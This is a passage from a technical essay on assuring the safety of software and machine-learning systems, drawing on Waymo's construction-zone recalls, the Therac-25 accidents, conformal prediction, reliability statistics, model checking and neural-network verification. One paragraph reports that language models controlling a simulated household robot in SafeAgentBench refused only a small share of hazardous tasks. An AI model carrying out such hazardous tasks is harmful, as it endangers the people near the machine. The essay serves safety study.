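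Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the United States. It told Reuters that the recall concerned "unusual circumstances", that it was still developing a remedy, and that no collisions or injuries had resulted (*Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, Claims Journal, 2026). A second recall the same day dealt with officers directing traffic by hand. Rivers puts the number of cars at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet.

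Distribution shift is a plausible explanation for only part of what happened in the May events. Waymo's filing with NHTSA attributes them to the software putting too much weight on avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Failing to recognise the zone fits distribution shift. Putting too much weight on other hazards is a different kind of error, since a car could detect the cones correctly and still drive between them to avoid something else. The filing does not specify which cause applied to which events, or which of the components involved are learned.

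The written domain offered no protection in either case. It included all freeways at all speeds, with no exception for construction, so a car that drove into a closed lane was still within it. Waymo reserved the right to restrict its cars further at any time, and these internal restrictions were the ones that mattered. A narrower domain might have allowed freeways only where the company had checked that day's planned closures, but that check would not have included an unplanned closure after a crash.

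Waymo's overall safety record does not show how often its cars fail at closures. Waymo says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and none of these incidents hurt anyone. But the crash comparison Waymo cited in its January 2026 letter was for surface streets, so it was weak evidence about freeways. A good average can also hide a repeated failure in one setting, as in the calculation above. Estimating the failure rate at closures would require knowing how many the cars passed correctly, and Waymo's recall filing for the spring events does not give that number.

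### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A limit written in advance cannot name every strange scene, so engineers also try to detect strangeness as it occurs. A common method uses the list of numbers, called features, that a network computes from an image on the way to its answer. If μ is the average of these features over the training data and Σ describes how they vary together, the distance of a new input with features z is

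D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

For a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the average. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold. Another method trains several networks separately and treats disagreement between them as a warning.

Training a model to estimate how probable each image is, and rejecting the improbable ones, can fail badly as a way to screen out unfamiliar images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) found that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which were not in their training data, than to photographs of the kind they were trained on.

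Even a detector that works can raise too many false alarms. If its threshold accepts 95 percent of familiar images and a camera supplies ten a second, it will raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Unfamiliarity also doesn't reliably indicate danger. A car with an odd paint job may be very different from all the training data but easy to avoid, while the detector may miss the danger of a closed lane because the cones, asphalt and lane markings appear thousands of times in that data.

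Engineers also have to decide what happens after an alarm. Zheng and colleagues recommend a written contract for each learned component, listing the conditions the component assumes, such as sensor quality and maximum delay, and the properties its output should have. When an assumption fails, the component should report "unknown" along with its confidence and the source of its data. The planner can then slow down instead of acting on a wrong answer that looks normal.

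### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to attach an error margin to a model's answers without knowing how the model works. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle. Engineers collect n scenes that played no part in training, measure the true distances, and record the size of the error in each. These are the calibration scores. For a target error rate α, the margin is the score with rank

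k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 scores and a target of 5 percent, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the margin is the 95th smallest score.

If that score is 1.8 metres and the network estimates a distance of 45 metres, the predicted range is 43.2 to 46.8 metres. A conservative braking guard would use the lower figure.

If the new scene comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all 100 errors are sorted from lowest to highest. The new error is within the margin if it ranks among the lowest 95, which has a probability of 95 percent. This argument holds for any network, however bad, because a bad network gets a wide margin.

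The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the scenes, old and new, would be equally probable in any order. A freeway scene added to 99 city scenes breaks this condition because there is reason to expect its error to be among the largest. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero and are twice as large on freeways, a margin that covers 95 percent of city errors covers only about 67 percent of freeway errors. The software would still display "95 percent", so the display would not alert an engineer to a change they would want to catch.

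Even without a shift, the 95 percent is an average over all scenes and all possible calibration sets. For a particular set of 99 scores, the true coverage typically differs from 95 percent by about two percentage points. Coverage can also vary between situations. If construction zones make up a tenth of the scenes, a method that covers 60 percent of them and 99 percent of the rest still meets its target. And if the network misses the obstacle, it produces no distance estimate to apply a margin to.

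The same arithmetic can turn a novelty score into an alarm that goes off on at most 5 percent of familiar inputs. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee how many unfamiliar inputs the alarm will catch.

Two extensions deal with shift directly. One gives more weight to calibration scenes that resemble those in use. It needs a good estimate of how much more common each kind of scene has become, and it can't help with a kind that never appeared in calibration. The other adjusts the target after each prediction:

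α_new = α_old + γ(α − miss),

where miss is 1 if the true value fell outside the margin and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the step. Each miss widens the next margins. Over a long run, the share of misses approaches the target even if conditions change. But the system has to learn the true answer soon afterwards, and the margins widen only after it has been wrong, which is too late if the first miss is a collision.

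### Pretrained models in robots

Vision-language-action models are designed to reuse existing models. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a typical one, with 7 billion parameters. Its developers joined an existing language model to two existing image models and trained the result on about 970,000 recordings of robots at work. The earlier training lets the robot recognise many objects and interpret instructions that no robot recording contains. The robot also inherits whatever gaps the web text and pictures had, and its developers cannot list those gaps.

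Some assumptions are explicit. OpenVLA divides each dimension of movement into 256 steps across a range taken from the training data, excluding the most extreme 1 percent of movements at each end. The model outputs step numbers, which ordinary software converts into physical movements using the ranges stored for a particular robot. If the software uses another robot's ranges, the same output produces a different movement. This problem is similar to Ariane 5's, and just as easy to check for if somebody thinks to do so.

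Two evaluations altered LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) varied the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Models that completed over 90 percent of the standard tasks had success rates as low as 0 percent on the altered ones. Some kept making the same grasping movement after the experimenters replaced the target with an irrelevant object or the instruction with gibberish. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested seven kinds of change and found that modest changes in the camera's viewpoint or the arm's starting pose could cut success from 95 percent to below 30 percent. Rewording the instructions made little difference, apparently because the models largely ignored them.

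These results are from simulation, and the models had been trained on the standard LIBERO tasks, so they may reflect narrow final training more than a weakness the models inherited. A failed task is also not necessarily dangerous, but an arm that reaches for whatever is now in the cup's old place could hurt someone whose hand is there. Collisions are more direct evidence of danger, and the unshielded robot in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* collided in more than a quarter of its real runs.

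A language model's caution in conversation may not carry over to action either. *SafeAgentBench* (2024) gave language models control of a simulated household robot and 750 tasks, many of them hazardous. The most cautious system refused only 10 percent of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions. Newer models may do better, but a developer would have to test that on the robot, because refusals in chat don't show that a model will refuse hazardous tasks when it controls a robot.

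Zheng and colleagues want such models to help build an explicit description of the scene, which conventional software can check before anything moves. The models would not control the machine directly. This proposal is a research agenda without trial results, and it gives up some of the simplicity that makes these models attractive. Developers can take a more modest step now. A robot can use ordinary instruments to measure camera viewpoint and starting pose, the two changes that hurt performance so much in *LIBERO-Plus*. Its developers can specify numerical ranges for both in the operational design domain and prevent the robot from starting outside them.

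## Failure probabilities and what they can prove

AECL's 1983 fault tree assigned, without justification, a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the computer selecting the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to it selecting the wrong mode. Leveson and Turner quote no unit for these figures, so they could be per hour or per treatment. If they are rates per hour, the computer would select the wrong energy about once in 11 million years of continuous operation and the wrong mode about once in 28,000 years. Three years after the analysis, the Tyler machine used X-ray settings for electron treatments twice within three weeks.

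### How a number closed an inquiry

AECL blamed the Hamilton overdose on a faulty position switch, and changed the mechanism and the software so that the computer could still work out the position if one switch failed. It then told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. But in its final report to the FDA on the accident, AECL wrote that it could not be firm about the cause. Leveson and Turner guess that the company had combined the failure probability of a switch, typically about 10⁻⁵, with those of the other interlocks. That calculation would leave out the software, which probably caused the accident.

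AECL modified the Yakima machine in early September 1985, and it overdosed a patient there in December. The hospital's physicist later explained that the staff had ruled out an overdose because they had read AECL's letter, worked out that five orders of magnitude meant an improvement of 10,000,000 percent, and "did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction". AECL did not investigate when Yakima reported the injury, partly because of the same risk assessment, according to *Medical Devices*. It told the hospital on 24 February 1986 that the machine could not have caused the damage, less than four weeks before the first overdose at Tyler.

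In the safety analysis it finished in 1988, AECL used a "generic failure rate" of 10⁻⁴ per hour for software events. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, reports that the company based this rate on the software's past performance. The number is believable as an average. If eleven machines had each run 2,000 hours a year for two years, six overdoses would be a rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The running hours are a guess, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the rate to be anywhere near the earlier 10⁻¹¹.

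AECL wrongly applied one rate to every kind of software error. Leveson and Turner compare this to giving every part of a car, from the brakes to the radio, the same probability of failure. They agree with AECL's analysts that a fault tree is still useful without reliable probabilities, because it shows which failures, alone or in combination, lead to harm.

### What failure-free experience shows

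A record of use without accidents does support a numerical claim, though usually a modest one. Suppose that each use of a machine fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n.

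The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p when p is small. If the true risk were higher than 3/n, a failure-free record of that length would occur less than 5 percent of the time. This is what "95 percent confidence" means here, and it is a weaker claim than saying the machine has a 95 percent probability of being safe.

| Experience without a failure | Highest risk compatible with it |
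|---|---|
| 500 patients, as at Tyler before March 1986 | 0.6 percent per patient |
| 2,700 hours, AECL's figure for the software's testing | About 1 in 900 per hour |
| 30,000 hours | 10⁻⁴ per hour, AECL's later figure for software |
| 3 billion hours (340,000 years) | 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| 300 billion hours (34 million years) | 10⁻¹¹ per hour |

The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients over two years without a known accident. From that record, its staff could reasonably conclude that the risk to each patient was below about 0.6 percent. A risk near that limit would be far too high for a routine treatment, and the two overdoses that followed were consistent with it.

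Even that bound assumes a constant risk, but the risk at Tyler was probably rising as the operator's typing got faster. The word "known" also matters because the staff at Yakima had a patient with an overdose and recorded the cause as unknown.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour comes from US aviation rules, which set it as the limit for catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems but exclude software faults. The limit is less strict than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure. However, demonstrating this rate by testing would require running a system for 340,000 years, which is impossible.

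### The limits of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined whether any statistical method could overcome this problem. They considered a flight computer whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. If one copy were tested, the first failure would take an average of 1.1 million years to appear. With ten thousand copies, it would still take 114 years, and projects can rarely afford to test more than ten.

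Developers sometimes try to shorten the wait by extrapolating from the bugs they have already fixed. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 fixes would satisfy the flight requirement. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it alone would take about 340,000 years.

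Another approach is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and choose the output by vote. As with the diverse perception systems that Bloomfield and Rushby assessed, the calculated failure rate is tiny only if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more simultaneous failures than would occur if the versions failed independently.

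Their versions failed often enough to be compared, but very reliable versions would not. Suppose that two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed that the versions fail independently would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of 1,000.

A program may well meet the 10⁻⁹ requirement even if no one can demonstrate it by running the program. Such a demonstration is feasible, however, for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. By Butler and Finelli's formula, testing would take only 1.3 years for a system that handles one input a day and needs a tenth of a second to test on each.

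Emergency shutdown systems come closest to this. British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure would support that figure. A plant that needed its shutdown system once a year would then face an unprotected emergency about once in 10,000 years, or roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour. This is a strong practical argument for a separate guard, but it holds only if the simulated emergencies resemble real ones, which is much harder to arrange for a car in traffic than for a reactor.

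### How many miles a car would need

Human drivers cause deaths far more often than airliner systems are allowed to fail, so a self-driving car that has to match human drivers has an easier standard to meet. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much driving would show that a car meets this standard. They started from the 2013 US rates of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

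| What the miles should show, with 95 percent confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than human drivers', if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The car's own rate to within 20 percent, if it is similar to human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate lower than human drivers', if the car is really 20 percent better | 11 billion | 161 million |

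The last row also requires an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety this way before selling the cars.

The figures are optimistic in one respect, because they treat the human rate as exactly known. That rate is an estimate, since perhaps a quarter of injuries go unreported, and it changes over time. Deaths per 100 million miles had fallen from 1.73 in 1994. On the other hand, it takes fewer miles to show that a car is better than human drivers if it is much more than 20 percent better. The calculation also assumes that the car and the kind of traffic it meets stay the same throughout.

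### Adding what engineers already believe

Nobody approves a machine on test results alone. Engineers also know how the developer designed it and how its predecessors performed, and Bayes' theorem is the standard way to combine such knowledge with new data. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used it to ask how far a clean test should raise a person's confidence. For someone who starts out knowing nothing, the chance that a program survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

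R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure justify only 50% confidence in a thousand more. To be confident of a million failure-free hours after testing for only a thousand, someone must have been almost that confident before the test.

A developer's record provides only limited evidence that its next product will meet its target. If n comparable projects have all succeeded, and nothing else is known, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, leaving a one in twelve chance that the next product misses its target. Littlewood and Strigini add that software engineers have no accepted measure of which projects are comparable. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but they judge that it still falls far short of what is needed.

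Conservative Bayesian inference is a later development of this approach. A full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which few engineers could defend. The conservative version asks for much less. The assessor might say only that, on the strength of the design and analysis, they have confidence θ that the failure probability is no more than some small value ε. The method then takes the most pessimistic belief compatible with that statement. To test the claim that the failure probability is no more than a larger value b, it puts θ at exactly ε and all the remaining belief just above b. After n uses without failure, confidence in the claim is at least

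θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

In this example, b is the human death rate from Kalra and Paddock, and ε is a tenth of b. An assessor who starts with 90 percent confidence (θ) that the car achieves ε needs about 76 million miles without a death to be 95 percent confident that it is no worse than human drivers. An assessor who starts at 50 percent needs about 300 million, more than the 275 million the simple calculation requires with no prior belief. The method makes pessimism explicit and guards against a conveniently chosen prior, but whether it reduces the required mileage depends on θ. Justifying a θ of 90 percent from the developer's record alone would take eight comparable systems that had all reached the target.

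### Waymo's crash record

Robotaxis have now driven far enough to give real evidence about injuries. Waymo (2026) reports more than 220 million miles without a human driver up to the end of March, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Difference from human drivers |
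|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 94 percent fewer |
| Airbag deployed | 82 percent fewer |
| Any reported injury | 82 percent fewer |

Waymo's data page gives the first figure as 47 fewer crashes, which implies about 50 expected crashes and three actual ones. A count that small can easily change by chance. If the expected count for human drivers is exact, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction runs from roughly 82 to 99 percent. Waymo's previous update reported a 92 percent reduction, and with so few crashes the rise to 94 is no evidence that the cars improved.

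The comparison also depends on the human benchmark. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers about mileage calculations in general, Koopman (2025) warns that human crash rates vary a great deal with conditions and that companies have an incentive to pick a rate that makes their vehicles look safer. For instance, a company could compare its driving in easy conditions with a human average that includes hard ones.

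Waymo's human benchmark still covers only surface streets. Release notes from Waymo (2025) list 2022 human data as the benchmark for miles driven between 2020 and mid-2025, and record that the company refocused its data page on the most severe outcomes in June 2025. But Waymo publishes the underlying files, so others can try a different benchmark. The advantage on serious injuries could plausibly disappear only if the benchmark overstated the human rate more than fivefold. The exact size of the advantage is open to dispute, but it is hard to argue that the cars were no safer than human drivers on those streets.

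Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries. At its reported pace of over 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have passed the 275-million-mile threshold in the summer of 2026, but that threshold applies only if no fatal crash has occurred. At that pace, the 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

### Repeatable faults and changing software

The Therac-25 is an extreme case of a system with a repeatable fault despite a low average failure rate. According to *Medical Devices*, its software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. Thirty thousand treatments without an overdose would put the average risk below one in 10,000. But an overdose was close to certain if the operator changed X-rays to electrons within eight seconds. The average was low because few operators did this.

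The same can happen in a fleet of cars. Suppose that a defect caused one serious crash per 100 million miles, always in the same situation. In 220 million miles it would cause about two, with an 11 percent chance of none. Even with two more crashes, Waymo's total would be 90 percent below the human benchmark. The defect would barely change the average, even though engineers could find and remove it.

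Such faults also weaken the statistics. Every car in the fleet runs the same software, so they can all make the same mistake on the same day, as when seven Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes on 18 May 2026. The formulas above treat each mile as an independent trial, so when failures cluster, the true uncertainty is wider than the calculated interval. Koopman objects more broadly that a net crash rate leaves out things that matter to the public, such as whether the cars drive negligently or shift risk from one group of people to another. Waymo's figures offer some reassurance about shifted risk. In December 2025 it reported 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86 percent fewer with cyclists.

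Software updates raise a harder problem, because anyone who adds up miles assumes that one system drove them all. Koopman points out that every update or change in the surroundings could invalidate earlier experience. Waymo's cars drove all 220 million published miles before the June 2026 construction-zone update.

Discarding all earlier miles after each update would be too strict. On the figures above, human drivers have about 0.23 serious-injury crashes per million miles. By the 3/n rule, a new version would need about 13 million miles without such a crash to show that it is no worse than human drivers, which would take the whole fleet more than three weeks. If Waymo updated its software every week, each version would be replaced before it had driven enough miles. But counting the old miles in full assumes that the update broke nothing. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can make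 a program worse by any amount, and that only a long period of running without trouble can rule this out. Most updates presumably leave most of a car's behaviour unchanged, so the old miles are still some evidence of safety. How much depends on what changed, which is hard to establish for a learned component because retraining can alter its response to any scene.

### Whether to use such numbers at all

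Leveson rejects probabilistic risk assessment for software. She writes that in 30 years of investigating software-related accidents and reading reports on them, she found in every case that somebody had used a risk assessment to convince decision makers that the accident could not happen. People often kept believing the assessment after the first accident had contradicted it, as AECL and the Yakima staff did. She also argues that calculating the probability of a specific software flaw is not useful, because anyone who knew enough to calculate it would know enough to fix the flaw.

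Leveson's alternative is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, set up after the loss of the *Thresher* in 1963. It accepts only "objective quality evidence", meaning statements of fact that someone can verify by observation, measurement or test, so predicted probabilities do not qualify. She reports that the Navy lost a submarine every three years on average before the programme, and none certified under it in the following 54 years.

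At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 18 submarines in that time, so luck cannot explain the change. But the record does not show that the ban on probabilities caused it, since a safety programme changes many other things. Leveson's experience of accidents is also a selective sample, because an investigator sees the risk assessments that preceded disasters and rarely those of machines that never hurt anyone.

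Littlewood and Strigini share her doubts about tiny probabilities, but they consider it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when engineers set them for everything around it. If an airliner needs a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, the requirement has to cover design errors too. Leaving software out of the calculation, as AECL did in 1983, amounts to giving it a failure probability of zero. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, even though it acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

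Some decisions must also be made without certainty. In February 1987 the FDA asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment with the Therac-25, but it allowed treatment when a patient's need outweighed the risk. Doctors who applied that rule had to estimate the risk. A regulator deciding whether to permit robotaxis must do the same, because the human drivers they would replace also injure and kill people.

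The two positions are closer than they sound. SUBSAFE's definition allows quantitative evidence, and anyone can check a count of failure-free hours. They conflict when someone uses that count to predict future failures, or multiplies estimates based on it to get a failure probability far lower than the operating experience supports. A risk estimate is defensible if it is given with its unit, the data behind it and the software version, and is no lower than those data allow.

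For software without such data, Littlewood and Strigini ask at least for a worst-case analysis, in which engineers assume the software performs badly and check how the result changes. In AECL's fault tree, this would have meant replacing the 4 × 10⁻⁹ for "wrong mode" with 1. The estimated risk from that branch would have increased by a factor of 250 million, and a reviewer would have seen how much the estimate of the patient's safety depended on one unsupported number.

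## Testing and formal verification of rare failures

AECL's 1983 fault tree left out programming errors on the assumption that extensive testing had reduced them, but the company had done little of the testing that finds such errors. Leveson and Turner report that its quality assurance manager testified to only a "small amount" of software testing on a simulator. AECL mostly tested the complete machine and apparently did very little unit testing, in which routines are tested one at a time. The manager told a meeting of Therac-25 users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that he meant "2,700 hours of use". When the FDA asked for a test plan, AECL replied that no single plan or report existed because staff had exercised the hardware and software over many years.

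In everyday use, a machine mostly repeats ordinary treatments. After the first overdose at Tyler, two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. Nobody yet knew that it depended on how fast the operator typed. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April 1986, and it overdosed a second patient four days later.

Even a test for a known fault is of little use if nobody reads the results. In 1987 AECL sent the FDA test data meant to show that it had fixed the editing fault. An FDA reviewer noted that the data "prove the exact opposite result", because, according to the table, the operator's correction still had no effect on the beam. AECL's manager said that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly and agreed to repeat the test.

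### How many tests would have found the Yakima fault

At Yakima, the program skipped the turntable check on every 256th pass through a routine. Suppose a tester repeats the operator's exact sequence, moving the turntable to the field-light position and then giving the "set" command at a random moment. Each trial has a 1 in 256 chance of hitting the fault. The chance of seeing it at least once in n independent trials is

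1 − (255/256)ⁿ,

which reaches 95 percent when n = ln 0.05 / ln(255/256) ≈ 765.4, or 766 trials. At two minutes each, they would take about 26 hours.

Running 766 trials is practical, but only for someone who already suspects this sequence. Ordinary treatments do not count towards the 766. The trials must also vary in timing. If the routine ran ten times a second, an automated test that always waited ten seconds would give the command at about the 100th pass every time and never reach the 256th.

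A unit test would have taken far less work. A programmer could have set the turntable to a wrong position, run the routine and the turntable check 256 times in a row, and checked whether the program reported a fault each time. This test would have been certain to find the error in less than half a minute. Testing a one-byte variable just past its limit of 255 is also standard practice, so the tester wouldn't have needed to foresee the accident.

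The Tyler fault had no such fixed probability, because it depended on typing speed. A slow typist would not have triggered it in a thousand runs. Ed Miller of the FDA concluded that testing is unlikely to discover every error that depends on an operator acting at a precise moment. He wanted machines designed to prevent a catastrophe when such an error occurs.

### Formal models of the Therac machines

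For its 1988 safety analysis, AECL hired a consultant to inspect the code. The consultant found "no execution path" that would make the beam shut-off or certain other functions perform incorrectly. Leveson and Turner could not see how anyone could be confident of this in a program with so many interacting tasks. The final report did not say whether the consultant used any tools or only read the code.

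Model checking uses a program to check whether a machine can reach an unsafe state. Engineers describe the machine as a finite set of states with transitions between them, and the program explores every reachable state. If it finds an unsafe state, it prints the steps that lead to it.

Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, built such models of the Therac-20 and the Therac-25. Each consists of a terminal, a beam and a turntable. A separate model describes the operator, who types "x" or "e", presses enter, waits for the "beam ready" message and presses "b". The safety requirement is

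G (X-ray beam fired → flattening filter in place),

where G means "at all times". Both machines meet it if the operator follows the normal procedure, so an ordinary check finds no difference between them.

The researchers therefore asked which departures from the procedure each machine could tolerate. They represented a departure as extra transitions in the operator's model, such as pressing the "up" key after choosing a mode. Their algorithm starts with an operator who can do anything at any point and removes extra transitions until no unsafe state is reachable. There are usually several ways to do this, and the algorithm finds every safe set of departures that would become unsafe if any more were added. For the Therac-25, this took about five seconds on a laptop.

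The Therac-20 tolerated strictly more operator errors than the Therac-25. When the operator typed "e", moved the cursor up and changed the entry to "x", the Therac-20 remained safe because its hardware blocked the X-ray beam until the filter was in place, while the Therac-25 could fire before the filter arrived. When the researchers changed the model's terminal to ignore keyboard input between the "beam ready" message and the turntable's arrival, the modeled Therac-25 became as tolerant as the Therac-20.

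This correction goes in the opposite direction from those at Tyler, where the operator changed X-rays to electrons. Both lead to the same hazard, an X-ray-strength beam without the filter, but the repair made in the model would probably not have helped at Tyler, because the turntable there had already reached the position for the corrected prescription and the beam current was wrong. A model checker covers every behaviour of the model, but somebody still has to decide what the model contains. This one has no field-light position and no overflowing counter, so the Yakima fault cannot appear in it.

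The number of possible combinations of departures grows exponentially, and most are physically absurd. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) uses language models to shorten the list. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the formal models, a description of the machine and the relevant physical laws, and asked for all realistic departures. A conventional program then checked every combination of the departures the language models proposed. Of 64 possible transitions for the Therac-25, GPT-5.2 proposed nine as realistic departures. The machine tolerated seven of these together, including repeated presses of the enter key, but it did not tolerate an operator selecting the electron beam and then making another selection.

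The check is exact, but it covers only the departures on the list. The researchers judged six of GPT's nine proposals feasible and eight of Claude's 21, with five in common. Together the two models proposed nine feasible departures, three of which were missing from GPT's list. Leaving out absurd departures saves time, but a realistic one left out could cause the next accident. The exhaustive method of 2023 is the safer choice for a machine this small.

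### Scenario testing and falsification

A car in traffic has far too many possible states to list, so engineers test it in simulated scenarios. Random scenarios are mostly easy, and a "pass" doesn't help engineers choose what to test next. Falsification replaces pass and fail with a score for how far the car was from violating a requirement, and searches for the scenario with the lowest score.

The requirement is written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. For example, "the car always stays more than 1 metre from the pedestrian" becomes

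G (d > 1), with the score ρ = the smallest value of d(t) − 1 during the drive,

where d(t) is the distance in metres at time t. A positive score means that the car met the requirement with that much to spare, and a negative score means that it broke it. Deadlines work in a similar way. For "brakes at some point within half a second", the score uses the strongest braking in that half second.

Suppose a parked van hides a pedestrian standing in the road until the car is x metres away. The car travels at 10 m/s, takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s², so it needs 13.3 metres to stop. The score is then x − 14.3:

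| Distance at which the pedestrian becomes visible | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 10.7 | Pass |
| 18 m | 3.7 | Pass |
| 15 m | 0.7 | Pass |
| 14 m | −0.3 | Fail |

The first three tests all pass, but the score falls across them, so the search program moves the van closer. Real searches vary many quantities at once, such as speeds, positions, lighting and the behaviour of other drivers.

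The method depends on a score that changes gradually. On the Therac-25, a score based on the patient's dose would not have guided the search, because corrections that took 20, 12 and 9 seconds all produced a normal dose. The score would have had to measure something closer to the fault, such as the time left before the magnets were set. An engineer who knew to measure that would already have been close to finding the error.

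Zheng and colleagues argue that test scenarios should vary things that matter to safety, such as pedestrians, junctions and visibility, rather than individual pixels. They also warn against measuring progress by the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate, since studies found that activating more neurons does not necessarily reveal more faults. They describe two systems that produce better scenarios. TARGET uses a language model to translate traffic rules into a restricted formal language, and ordinary software then checks the result and turns it into simulations. SAFE reconstructs crashes from accident reports, including their sketches of the road.

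Falsification cannot show that no failure exists, and it does not measure how often failures happen. If a search finds ten crashes in a thousand runs, that does not mean the crash rate on the road is 1 percent, because the search was designed to find crashes.

### Simulation and reality

Engineers are more likely to notice a simulator error that makes the simulated car crash where a real one would not than an error that hides a real crash, because they investigate crashes but have no reason to investigate a passed test. Searching for low scores makes false crashes more common, because the search will turn up any simulator defect that produces a crash, such as a pedestrian who moves impossibly fast.

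Physical motion is usually easier to simulate than what a camera sees, but the F-16 in Singletary and colleagues' tests still slightly exceeded its g-force limit because of a simplified model of the aircraft. The difference between simulation and reality can be greater for a learned perception component. It may rely on details of texture or glare that a simulator renders differently, so good results on simulated images are weak evidence of how it will perform on real ones.

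Engineers can replay recordings from real drives through the perception software, or repeat selected scenarios on a test track with dummies. The track tests should include scenarios that the simulated car passed narrowly. If the simulated braking distance may be wrong by a metre, a margin of 0.7 metres in simulation does not show that the real car would stop in time.

### Proving a bound for a neural network

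Testing samples a network's inputs, while verification tries to prove a statement about all inputs in a given range. Suppose x is a car's distance from the centre of its lane, from −1 metre on the left to 1 metre on the right, and a tiny network computes the strength of a steering correction:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

The function max(0, ·), called a ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Many networks contain thousands of ReLUs. An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

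The simplest method tracks the possible range of each number through the network. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is true but too weak to prove the requirement, because the method ignores that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x and cannot both be 1.

A better method keeps track of x by drawing a straight line above each ReLU. For x between −1 and 1,

h₁ ≤ (1 + x)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2.

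Adding the two cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. This proves the requirement for infinitely many values of x, which no number of tests could do.

In larger networks, the straight-line bounds are often too loose as well. The verifier then splits the problem into cases. In this example, it could treat x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 separately, and in each case one ReLU is switched off. Every ReLU that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could give 2³⁰⁰ cases. Practical tools use the bounds to rule out large groups of cases at once.

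### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The best-known test problem in this field comes from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It originally looked up its advice in tables that filled more than two gigabytes. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the tables in less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft) and chooses between "clear of conflict" and four kinds of turn. In 2017 researchers at Stanford University used a verification algorithm called Reluplex to prove that these networks met some requirements, and found inputs that violated others. One requirement was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

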